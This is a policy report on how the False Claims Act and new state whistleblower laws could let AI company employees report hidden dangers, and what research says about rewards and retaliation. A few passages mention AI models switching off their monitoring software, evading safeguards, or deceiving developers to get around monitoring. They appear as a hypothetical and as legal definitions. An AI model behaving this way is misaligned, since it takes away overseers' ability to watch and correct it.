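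A recent case suggests that the President has plenty of control over these suits when he wants it. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran some of the test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and alleged that the trials lacked scientific integrity. The government first declined to join her suit, then intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be costly to litigate (Willett, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026. But Judge Willett, who wrote the ruling, also wrote a separate opinion doubting that the act is constitutional, according to *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site.

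The Eleventh Circuit's decision upholding the private suits agrees with those of four other appeals courts, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2026). As of October 2026, similar arguments were pending in the Third Circuit, in a case over the largest judgment relators have won without the government. At least three Supreme Court justices think the question is worth hearing, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). If the Court struck down the private suits, the Justice Department could still sue for fraud, but an insider could no longer pursue a case without it.

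### Lying to a regulator

Most of what companies tell regulators is not a request for money. Volkswagen lied to the EPA to get certificates, and the EPA paid it nothing. A lie to a regulator can become a false claim only if it leads to a payment, for instance when a drug company deceives the FDA and Medicare then pays for the drug. Courts disagree about how closely the lie must be connected to the payment.

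Jeffrey D'Agostino sold medical devices for ev3, including Onyx, a liquid that doctors inject to block abnormal blood vessels in the brain. He alleged that ev3 had won FDA approval for Onyx by overstating the training it would give doctors and by disclaiming uses that it later promoted. In *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, rejected his claim. It held that he had to show that the alleged false statements actually caused the FDA to approve the device, not just that they could have influenced the agency. The FDA had left the approval in place for six years after learning of his allegations, and the judges did not want a jury to undo an approval that the agency had chosen to keep.

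Jeff and Sherilyn Campie, former employees of the drug company Gilead, alleged that it made HIV drugs with an ingredient from an unapproved factory in China while telling the FDA that the ingredient came from approved ones. They also said Gilead concealed bad test results when it later sought approval for the Chinese factory. In *Campie v. Gilead* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, let their case proceed, even though the government had continued to pay for the drugs. The judges thought a company should not be able to defend itself against a fraud charge with an approval it had won by fraud.

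Patients treated with Onyx got the device that the FDA had approved, whereas the Campies said that Gilead had substituted something else. A relator who can prove a substitution doesn't have to guess what the regulator would have done if it had known the truth. But the two courts also disagreed about the FDA's inaction after it heard the allegations. The First Circuit treated it as fatal to the case, while the Ninth Circuit thought the FDA might have had other reasons to leave the approval alone.

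The Campies' victory was of limited use because the government told the Supreme Court in 2018 that it would ask for their case to be dismissed if it went back to the trial court, partly to spare the FDA from demands for documents and testimony. An agency that a company has deceived may not want to spend years proving the deception in court, particularly if the evidence would show that the agency missed something.

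### Security flaws as false claims

James Glenn worked in Denmark for a company that sold Cisco's products. In 2008 he found that a hacker could break into Cisco's video-surveillance software, take control of the system and possibly reach the rest of a customer's network. He reported this to Cisco and lost his job the following year. He sued in 2011, after learning that the software was still on sale with the flaw. The buyers included the Secret Service, branches of the military and more than a dozen states.

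Cisco settled in July 2019 for $8.6 million, of which Glenn received about $1.6 million. His lawyers called it the first cybersecurity payout under the act. The claim was that the software failed to meet federal security standards and was therefore not worth what the government had paid. Cisco said there was no evidence that anyone had broken into a customer's system through the flaw.

Glenn's suit took eight years and stayed under seal until the settlement. Cisco publicly warned customers about the flaw and released a fix in 2013, two years after he sued. The seal protects an investigation into fraud, but it doesn't protect other people using a dangerous product, who may go on using it while lawyers negotiate.

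In July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million over sales to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The Justice Department alleged that Illumina had claimed its software met recognised cybersecurity standards without designing adequate security into it or giving enough support to the staff responsible. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought the suit and received $1.9 million, or about 19%. Illumina did not admit liability. The department said its claims did not depend on a breach having occurred, so a relator can sue before a weakness has hurt anyone.

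### What an AI company promises the government

Security promises are the promises in an AI contract most likely to support a suit, because they closely resemble the ones in these settlements. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the model. A buyer might reasonably demand promises about how the company guards the weights and about what the model does.

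| Promise in the contract | What could make it false | Likely difficulty for the relator |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights on systems that meet a named security standard | An internal audit found that required controls were missing | Proving how much less the model was worth to the buyer |
| Only vetted staff can reach the weights | Unvetted contractors had access | Officials may have known and kept paying |
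| The model passed certain safety tests | It failed some, or the company tested a different version | Showing that the tests affected the decision to buy |
| The model can do a particular job | The company faked or exaggerated its results | The buyer may have run its own trials |

A vague promise to develop AI responsibly would probably not support a suit, because nobody could prove it false. Exaggeration is easier to prove, and The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes overstating a company's use of AI as a kind of fraud that might come under the act.

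The Gilead and ev3 cases offer some guidance about safety tests. If a developer gave federal testers a cautious version of its model and then sold the Pentagon a different one under the same name, that would be a substitution like the one the Campies alleged. If the Pentagon got the same model the testers saw, but the developer had hidden some bad results from the testers, the relator's position would be closer to D'Agostino's. She would need good evidence that officials would have refused to buy the model if they had known about the results, and those officials may not want to say so.

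Many serious dangers fall outside the act. The engineer whose unreleased model could help a beginner make a virus has no false claim to report, because nobody has billed the government for the model. That remains true even if her company lies about the result to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which doesn't pay for the models it tests, or has a large Pentagon contract for another product. She might have a case only if the government bought this model and the company had made a promise that the virus result showed to be false.

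A relator would also need to know about the billing, because federal courts require her to describe the fraud in detail, and some want an example of an actual false invoice. At a large AI company, the test results may be known only to researchers and the contract only to sales staff.

The government's power to dismiss suits could be another obstacle. The May 2026 agreements let the Pentagon use these companies' models on classified networks, where the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. An administration that wanted the models in service quickly could also argue that a suit conflicted with its policy, as the government did against Jackson.

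### Recertification every 90 days

A company that keeps quiet about a danger usually hasn't made a false statement about it. A Senate bill would change that for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers by requiring them to report certain dangers and to confirm regularly that their reports are complete.

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. The bill would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts involving AI, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). They would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill is with the Senate Armed Services Committee. If Congress passed it, the Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

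These suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access to their models and prevent theft. They would also report suspected espionage, sabotage and unauthorised access. Vincent adds that reportable incidents include cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. A company would submit all this with its bid and certify at least once every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from when it discovered that the problem was material.

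Suppose a supplier certifies its information on January 1. On February 1 its researchers find that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. On February 10 the company concludes that this is material, so it has until February 17 to notify the Pentagon. It doesn't notify the Pentagon, and on April 1 it certifies that its earlier information is still accurate and complete and sends an invoice for $10 million.

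Under an ordinary contract, the company might lawfully have kept the February result secret, but under the bill its April certificate would be a knowingly false statement made to get paid. A researcher with the February results and a copy of the certificate would have most of what she needed for a suit. The missed deadline alone would be a weaker basis, because failing to send a notice is not a request for government money. But the company could stay silent for at most 90 days before it had to disclose the problem or sign a false statement.

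The Justice Department has already used a similar approach in cybersecurity. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon in January 2021 that it scored 104 on a security scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the whistleblower who had brought the suit received $851,000. The settlement also covered other security failures, but the outdated score made it easy to compare what the company knew with what it had told the Pentagon.

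Suppliers would also submit this information with their bids, so a lie could make them liable for the whole contract. When a company wins a contract by fraud, courts can treat every later invoice under it as a false claim. On a $100 million contract, treble damages could in theory reach $300 million, of which the relator would receive between $45 million and $90 million. A court would probably award much less if the model had done useful work for the Pentagon.

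The relator would still have to prove materiality. The Secretary could help the relator by making an accurate certificate a condition of payment, but under *Escobar* that alone would not prove materiality. It would help more if the Pentagon had withheld money from another supplier that failed to report. If the Pentagon routinely accepted late or incomplete reports and paid anyway, relators would soon find it hard to prove that the certificates were material.

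The seven-day deadline runs from the discovery that a problem is material, so a company might put off deciding whether it is. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under the False Claims Act, but a relator would have to show that her managers had avoided the question, not merely that they were still looking into it.

The bill could also make it harder for a relator to collect evidence. It calls for suppliers to describe how they guard against insider threats, by which the sponsors mean employees who steal or sabotage models. An employee who copies confidential test results for the Justice Department may look like a thief to security staff watching for unusual downloads. Courts have often protected relators who took only the documents they reasonably needed, but that protection comes after the company has noticed the copying.

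## Evidence on whether rewards and protection change behaviour

A researcher who copies test results for the Justice Department risks her career for a payment that may never come. Economists and accounting scholars have studied whether the law persuades more people to take that risk, whether companies behave better as a result, and what happens to the people who report. Their evidence on rewards is fairly encouraging, but they have much less evidence that protection from retaliation works by itself.

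The effects of rewards and protection are hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. If reports rise after a new law, insiders may have become more willing to talk, or there may be more fraud to report. If the law deters fraud, reports could fall.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) uses shareholder suits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers excluded suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with a few other kinds, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

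The companies' managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. Employees revealed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, which was more than any other group. Auditors found 16 and the SEC found 10. The figure for employees may be higher, because a fraud that a worker secretly leaked to a reporter would count as the reporter's discovery.

The study's best-known result concerns health care, where employees can bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether workers in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing. They also checked whether health-care companies have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what executives do, but neither explained the gap. The comparison may understate the effect of money, since the other industries include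 defence contractors, whose employees can also sue.

The numbers are small, however. The published percentages are consistent with 7 of 17 cases in health care and 19 of 135 elsewhere. If a journalist had uncovered three of those seven first, the health-care figure would have been 24%. Health care also has written billing rules that let a clerk recognise a false claim, and lawyers who specialise in these suits. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of these advantages.

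The evidence on protection from Dyck and colleagues is discouraging but thin. After Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees of listed companies protection in 2002, their share of fraud discoveries fell from 18% to 13%. That doesn't prove that fewer employees spoke up, because auditors became much more active over the same period and their share rose from 6% to 24%. The study also covers only about two years under the new law. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection is little help to someone whom coworkers shun and managers will never promote, and no help if the fraud bankrupts the employer.

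### What a whistleblower adds to a case

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched SEC and Justice Department enforcement actions over false accounts since 2002 with 934 allegations of financial misconduct from complaints that employees had filed with OSHA. In cases with a whistleblower, companies and their staff paid higher penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

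*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the research, indicates the size of these differences, though it covers a longer period and its figures are not those of the final article. Of the 1,133 enforcement actions it counted between 1978 and 2012, 145 involved a whistleblower. After allowing for company size, the length and seriousness of the violation, and whether the company had cooperated, it found that cases with a whistleblower ended with about $77 million more in penalties for the company, $39 million more for its employees, and nearly 22 more months in prison. These cases also took about ten months longer, perhaps because investigators had more to look into.

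Serious frauds probably attract both whistleblowers and heavy penalties, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The earlier version also counted any complaint made between the start of the violation and the end of the proceedings, so some whistleblowers may have come forward when investigators already had most of what they needed.

Both versions leave out reports that led to no enforcement. Call and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can miss even a credible warning. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, says he reported his concerns about Bernard Madoff's investment fund to the SEC five times, beginning in May 2000. Madoff was running a huge Ponzi scheme, and the SEC did not stop it before it collapsed in 2008.

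### Whether companies behave better

The simplest test of deterrence is to follow companies after an employee has accused them. Wilde (2017) did this with OSHA's records in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*. His sample had 317 listed companies, according to *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO. The accused companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies that had faced no such complaint, and the difference lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

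An accusation also brings in auditors, lawyers and sometimes new managers, any of whom might correct the accounts. Wilde's result therefore suggests that a complaint does some good at the company concerned, but not that the law deters companies whose employees have said nothing. He could observe only employees who complained of retaliation, so the study leaves out people who tipped off an agency without their employer finding out.

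Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tried to measure the wider effect. Dodd-Frank's awards reached all listed American companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group to compare them with. But by 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own versions of the False Claims Act that covered financial fraud. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, an insider who reported accounting fraud at the company could argue that the fraud had cheated the state, and claim a reward.

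Suppose one of these pension funds owned shares in company A but not in company B. Before 2011, an insider at A could already hope for a reward, while an insider at B could not. Dodd-Frank then offered a reward to both. If rewards deter fraud, B's accounts should have improved more than A's, because the change was bigger for B.

That is what Berger and Lee found. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% in companies like B, relative to companies like A. They combine the midpoint, 17%, with a rough outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud:

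0.17 × 11.2% ≈ 1.9%.

On these figures, the awards kept about one large company in fifty from committing fraud.

Berger and Lee's study is probably the best evidence that the SEC's awards deter anyone, but it doesn't count actual frauds. It uses the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's published figures how likely it is to have manipulated its accounts. A company could lower its score by becoming more honest or by keeping its figures from looking odd. The results also depend on the method. Berger and Lee put the effect of the state laws at 11.5%, whereas the estimate in Lee's 2017 dissertation was 7%. The state laws did have more effect where they offered whistleblowers more money, which supports Berger and Lee's case.

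A second test of Dodd-Frank had a similar result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes research by Wiedman and Zhu, who looked for companies that booked unusually large amounts of income before any cash arrived. They found less of this after the program began. This measure is also indirect, and companies may report aggressively without breaking the law.

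Medicare offers stronger evidence, because researchers can see what it paid. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied several successful qui tam suits over Medicare fraud and compared later spending with an estimate of what it would have been without them. He concluded that suits which settled for $1.9 billion had saved Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence. He also estimated that all whistleblower health-care suits cost the government no more than $108.5 million in fiscal 2018, according to *New Economic Study*, a law firm's summary on whistleblower.law.

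Leder-Luis chose large suits that succeeded, so the average suit probably saves much less for each dollar it recovers. But he also didn't count savings from companies that stopped cheating after they saw a competitor pay. To check whether the suits led doctors to withhold treatment that patients needed, he examined a case about fraudulent spine surgery and found that patients' health improved slightly.

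Whistleblowing can deter people even when nobody offers a reward. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2017) studied leaks of customer data from banks in tax havens. After the first leak, customers suddenly moved deposits out of the havens. Banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value, especially those most involved, while banks with no known ties to evasion were unaffected. Later leaks had smaller effects. Customers and investors seem to have reacted to the risk of exposure, which suggests that a reward deters fraud only to the extent that it makes exposure more likely.

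Rewards may deter wrongdoing less among people who depend on each other. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviews a laboratory experiment by Abbink and Wu in which rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between people who met only once, but had little effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Colleagues who have worked together for years are more like the second group.

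### What happens to people who report

In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues collected, ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers concealed their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. Many had to change industry, and some left town to escape harassment. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

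Three successful qui tam suits in the sample paid whistleblowers an average of $46.7 million, but that average covers only two people. Donald McLendon is listed for both of the $35 million payments. Jim Alderson won $70 million in a case about the hospital company Quorum, after losing his job and moving to five different towns. The qui tam cases that had paid out took between five and ten years.

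These whistleblowers all chose to speak, presumably because they thought it was worth the consequences. Employees who expected worse treatment probably kept quiet, so a sample of whistleblowers would miss them.

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 relators whose suits had Justice Department backing and recovered money. Their payments ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, and many thought this small for the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Relators who lost may well have had a worse time, as Bankhead (2010) notes in a report on the study. Those interviewed were also recalling events from years earlier and may have wanted to appear in a good light.

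None of this shows how much worse off the whistleblowers would have been without legal protection. But retaliation is common even where the law forbids it, and few complaints to OSHA succeed, at least in aviation.

### Objections to paying whistleblowers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority made the best-known official case against rewards in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), after a parliamentary commission on banking asked them to study the American programs. They thought payments would be unlikely to bring in more or better information. IR Magazine's *UK regulators recommend against creating whistleblower rewards program* reports that they also feared malicious reports, employees luring colleagues into crime to collect a reward, and payments to people who already had a duty to report.

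The regulators pointed out that the United States had paid "no more than a handful" of whistleblowers under the 2010 law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That argument is weaker now, because the SEC's program was only about three years old at the time and securities cases take longer than that to produce awards. The program had paid only 34 people by 2016, and most of its awards came later. In its *Bank of England Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers Report* (2018), the National Whistleblower Center told the Bank's governor that the regulators' note was misleading and that people were still using it to argue against rewards.

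Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) make a similar complaint in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, saying that even important institutions have made claims about rewards that lack empirical support or contradict independent research. They are right that the 2014 note looks weak beside the later evidence, but they can be too generous to studies that support their own view. Their review says several recent studies have found the "holy grail" of deterrence, although at least one of these infers misconduct from patterns in company accounts.

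**False and trivial reports.** An American whistleblower gets paid only if a case succeeds, which should discourage people from inventing one. Dyck and colleagues looked for signs of abuse in health care and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous there than in other industries. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they counted shareholder suits, not tips or suits by employees.

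Weak reports can still waste a lot of an agency's time, and two people sent the SEC nearly half of its tips in fiscal 2025. The right size for a reward therefore depends partly on how easily officials can recognise a bad report. Nyreröd and Spagnolo discuss a theoretical model by Givati in which whistleblowing enforces the law better than policing when the risk of false reports is small enough.

A reward can also make an honest witness less believable. When American officials considered paying people who reported price-fixing, they worried that defence lawyers would tell juries the witness was testifying for money. Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest paying the first person or company to report the conspiracy and calling a second, unpaid participant to testify. That could work for a cartel, which has several members, but not for a fraud that only one engineer knows about.

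**Bypassed internal reporting.** Companies often argue that rewards lead employees to go to the government before anyone inside can fix the problem. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, recommends limiting whistleblowers to 10% of the recovery if they sue without first using their employer's reporting system, and capping any award at $15 million.

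Most insiders seem to raise problems with their employer first. In the drug-company interviews, 18 of the 22 relators who had worked for the companies they sued said they had first tried to fix the problem internally. The group is small and was describing its own conduct, but its accounts are evidence against the idea that insiders rush to court.

Some of the companies that argued the SEC's whistleblower program would damage internal controls did not have much to lose. Companies that lobbied over the program had weaker internal compliance systems than those that did not, with less emphasis on employee reports and less independent channels for them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. American share prices also rose relative to Canadian and global ones on key dates before the program began, so investors apparently did not expect it to do serious damage to companies' internal controls.

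Internal reporting is still worth preserving. In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of internal hotline records from a large number of American companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more went on to pay less in government fines and face fewer serious lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both busy hotlines and fewer legal problems, so hotline use may not explain the whole difference. But the finding suggests that companies would lose something useful if rewards led employees to stop using hotlines, though nobody has shown that rewards have this effect.

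An employee whose award depends on the size of the penalty might delay reporting so that the fraud grows. This objection has the least evidence either way. Scheetz and Wall asked office workers and managers what they would do about frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC award. Those who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to delay. In follow-up interviews, people were confused about whether an award depended on the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions, even after reading the rule.

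These choices were hypothetical, and a real employee who waits may receive a smaller award or lose it to a colleague. The SEC has reduced awards for late tips, which shows that some whistleblowers delay, but not that money causes the delay, since people also wait out of fear.

According to Compliance Week, the British government worried in 2014 that rewards would make people more suspicious of all whistleblowers and leave some employees more interested in policing their employer than working for it. Psychologists also worry that someone who would have reported out of duty may feel less obliged to do so once a reward is offered.

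Two experiments differ on whether rewards weaken people's other motives for reporting misconduct. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had people decide in a laboratory whether to report a manager's fraud. Rewards made reports considerably more likely and did little to weaken other motives. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described misconduct at work to about 2,000 employees and varied whether the law protected them from retaliation, required them to report, fined them for silence or rewarded them for reporting. For people who found the misconduct morally offensive, money was often unnecessary, and a small reward could even put them off. The size of the reward mattered a great deal to people who were less troubled.

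These results are compatible if a large reward mainly recruits people who would otherwise not bother to report. They are evidence against small payments, which may offend people who would report without payment and still not persuade the others. But participants in both experiments were not risking their careers, so the experiments could not show how much protection matters to employees who depend on their salary and could face retaliation from a manager.

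### From fraud to safety

George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran nuclear power plants, is one of the few people in these studies who reported a danger. He came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. He appears in the study by Dyck and colleagues only because shareholders later sued the company. His co-workers turned against him, and he said he would not do it again. The evidence on retaliation probably applies to safety as well as fraud, since managers and colleagues can resent an engineer's report as much as an accountant's.

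The evidence on detection and deterrence is harder to apply. A hospital clerk who reports a false bill can show investigators the bill and the patient's file. But if a researcher at an AI company believes a test shows that a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and her colleagues think the test was badly designed, no file will settle the disagreement. A manager who chooses the more comfortable reading of an ambiguous test therefore has much less to fear from a report than one who bills for treatment that nobody gave, since investigators can confirm the false billing. If a manager at the AI company deleted the test or changed the result, however, the case would look much more like fraud, and the existing evidence would be a better guide.

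False reports would also pose a different problem in disputes over safety. In fraud cases, critics worry mostly about people who exaggerate or lie for money. In safety disputes, many mistaken reports would come from honest people with good credentials, and an agency would need experts to identify the correct ones. The American programs avoid some of this work by paying only after a penalty, but a warning that prevents an accident may never lead to a penalty.

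Researchers would also struggle to measure whether a safety program worked. Leder-Luis could compare Medicare spending before and after a suit, and Berger and Lee had the published accounts of many companies. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, they publish no standard measure of hidden danger, and a year without a disaster would be little evidence that the program worked.

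People who report safety risks may also have different motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity rather than promise not to criticise the company, evidently did not need a reward. If many AI researchers feel as strongly, Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that protection could do more than money to encourage them to report. But conscience alone may not be enough. In the laboratory experiment by Butler and colleagues, the prospect of other people's judgment made participants less likely to report harm when the public knew little about it. An employee who warns about an unreleased model is in much the same position, because hardly anyone outside the company knows what the model can do.

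## What AI employees may report under laws now in force

A researcher who would report a dangerous model out of conscience still needs a law that covers her report, and the model might not break any rule. Since January 1, 2026, California has protected some AI employees who warn of a danger even if their company has done nothing illegal. A similar law took effect in Connecticut on October 1, 2026, and another takes effect in Illinois on January 1, 2027.

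New York's labour law and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive are general laws that protect many more kinds of worker than AI-specific laws do. A US federal statute also protects people who work for government contractors. None of these three laws provides for a financial award.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency act | The state attorney general, any federal authority, a superior, or a safety colleague with power to investigate | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees |
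| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | The same safety staff for dangers; any employee for violations of law | The same kind of danger, or a violation of law | People inside the company for dangers; public bodies for violations | A penalty of up to $1,000, paid to the state; a lawsuit under an older law for violations |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | The same safety staff under the AI act; any employee under the state's Whistleblower Act | As in California; under the Whistleblower Act, any substantial and specific danger or violation of law | The state's emergency agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior | A lawsuit under the Whistleblower Act |
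| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | A lawsuit for the job, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The company or an authority; in some cases the public | Compensation and interim relief under each country's law |
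| Federal, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | A substantial and specific danger, or serious misconduct on a contract or grant | Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement or responsible managers | An official investigation, then a lawsuit |

### Covered employees and catastrophic risk in California

*California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its special protection covers only those developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to death, injury or property damage, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They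 also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

A biologist who tests models for knowledge of weapons clearly qualifies under California's definition. An engineer who trains the same model and sees her results may not, and a salesman almost certainly doesn't. But the people who notice a problem often have jobs other than testing for it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, developed engines, so a definition like California's might well have left them out.

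A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

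A model that might kill 20 people by disabling a hospital's computers falls below the threshold. So does a chatbot that encourages many users to harm themselves, because their deaths would not come from one incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere, and a developer can argue that its model only repeats such information.

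An employee can avoid the question of scale by reporting a breach of the state's transparency act. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. It also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who can show that an internal result contradicts a public statement probably has an easier case than one who must argue about how many people a model could kill.

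California's law would help the engineer whose unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a virus, if she works in California and is on the safety staff. The law covers models still in development and reports to any federal authority, so her employer may not enforce a contract that stops her from warning the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The federal trade-secret immunity still wouldn't apply to her.

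The whistleblower section's list of recipients omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports there and any member of the public may report an incident there. An employee would therefore be safer writing to the attorney general. The list also leaves out journalists and outside safety groups.

### The anonymous channel, notices and lawsuits

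Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an internal way to report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors quarterly. If the employee accuses an officer or director, that person doesn't receive the report.

This would have prevented one of the failures at Volkswagen, where the engineers' objection went no further than a senior manager, who told them to carry on. But the rule keeps a report only from accused officers and directors, so a middle manager who may have hidden the result could still see it. Anonymity may also give little protection on a small team. If three people saw a test, a manager can probably guess which of them reported it.

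Every frontier developer must also tell its covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice in the workplace at all times, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgement. These notices are an inexpensive remedy for the problem with OpenAI's old contracts, which could silence people who didn't know what the law allowed.

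An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the contributing-factor test, and the burden of proof is divided as it is in aviation. Unlike an airline worker, she can go directly to court. She can also ask for an early injunction, which a judge should grant if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction, though the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. An early injunction could be worth more than later damages to someone who would otherwise wait years, as John Barnett did at Boeing.

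The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 claim that their dismissal will have this effect, while the company alleges a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers could get an injunction only if they also had a reasonable case that they had made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to their dismissal.

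The act's section on retaliation provides for legal fees and injunctions but doesn't list back pay or damages, which an employee would have to seek under other California law. The act's fines of up to $1 million apply to false statements, missing reports and failures to follow safety frameworks, not to retaliation.

The number of employees who have used the law isn't yet public. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employees' reports the office has reviewed. The employees' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

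### Whether California's law is too narrow

*Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a California Legislature analysis of the bill, names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. An early version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks, but the final text covers only employees.

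Critics think California conceded too much in its AI law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the law with protecting internal reports, giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, calls it an "imperfect law" but the best any state offers, and argues that whistleblowers should be able to recover what they lose by speaking up.

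Legislators justified the law's limits in the act's findings. They wanted to alert officials to the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they described whistleblower protection as a key way to increase transparency. They also had a practical reason to limit the law, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

SB 53 also leaves in place the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, under which an engineer outside the safety staff can still report a breach of the transparency act. SB 53's narrow definition of covered employees therefore mainly hurts people who want to warn about a danger that breaks no law.

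The high threshold is easier to defend than the narrow group of employees. Without a threshold, the attorney general could receive every complaint about a faulty chatbot. But protecting another engineer places very little burden on a company unless it wants to punish her. The burden on business is a reason to limit the notices and the anonymous channel to certain staff, but a much weaker reason to let companies fire other employees for reporting.

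### Illinois and Connecticut

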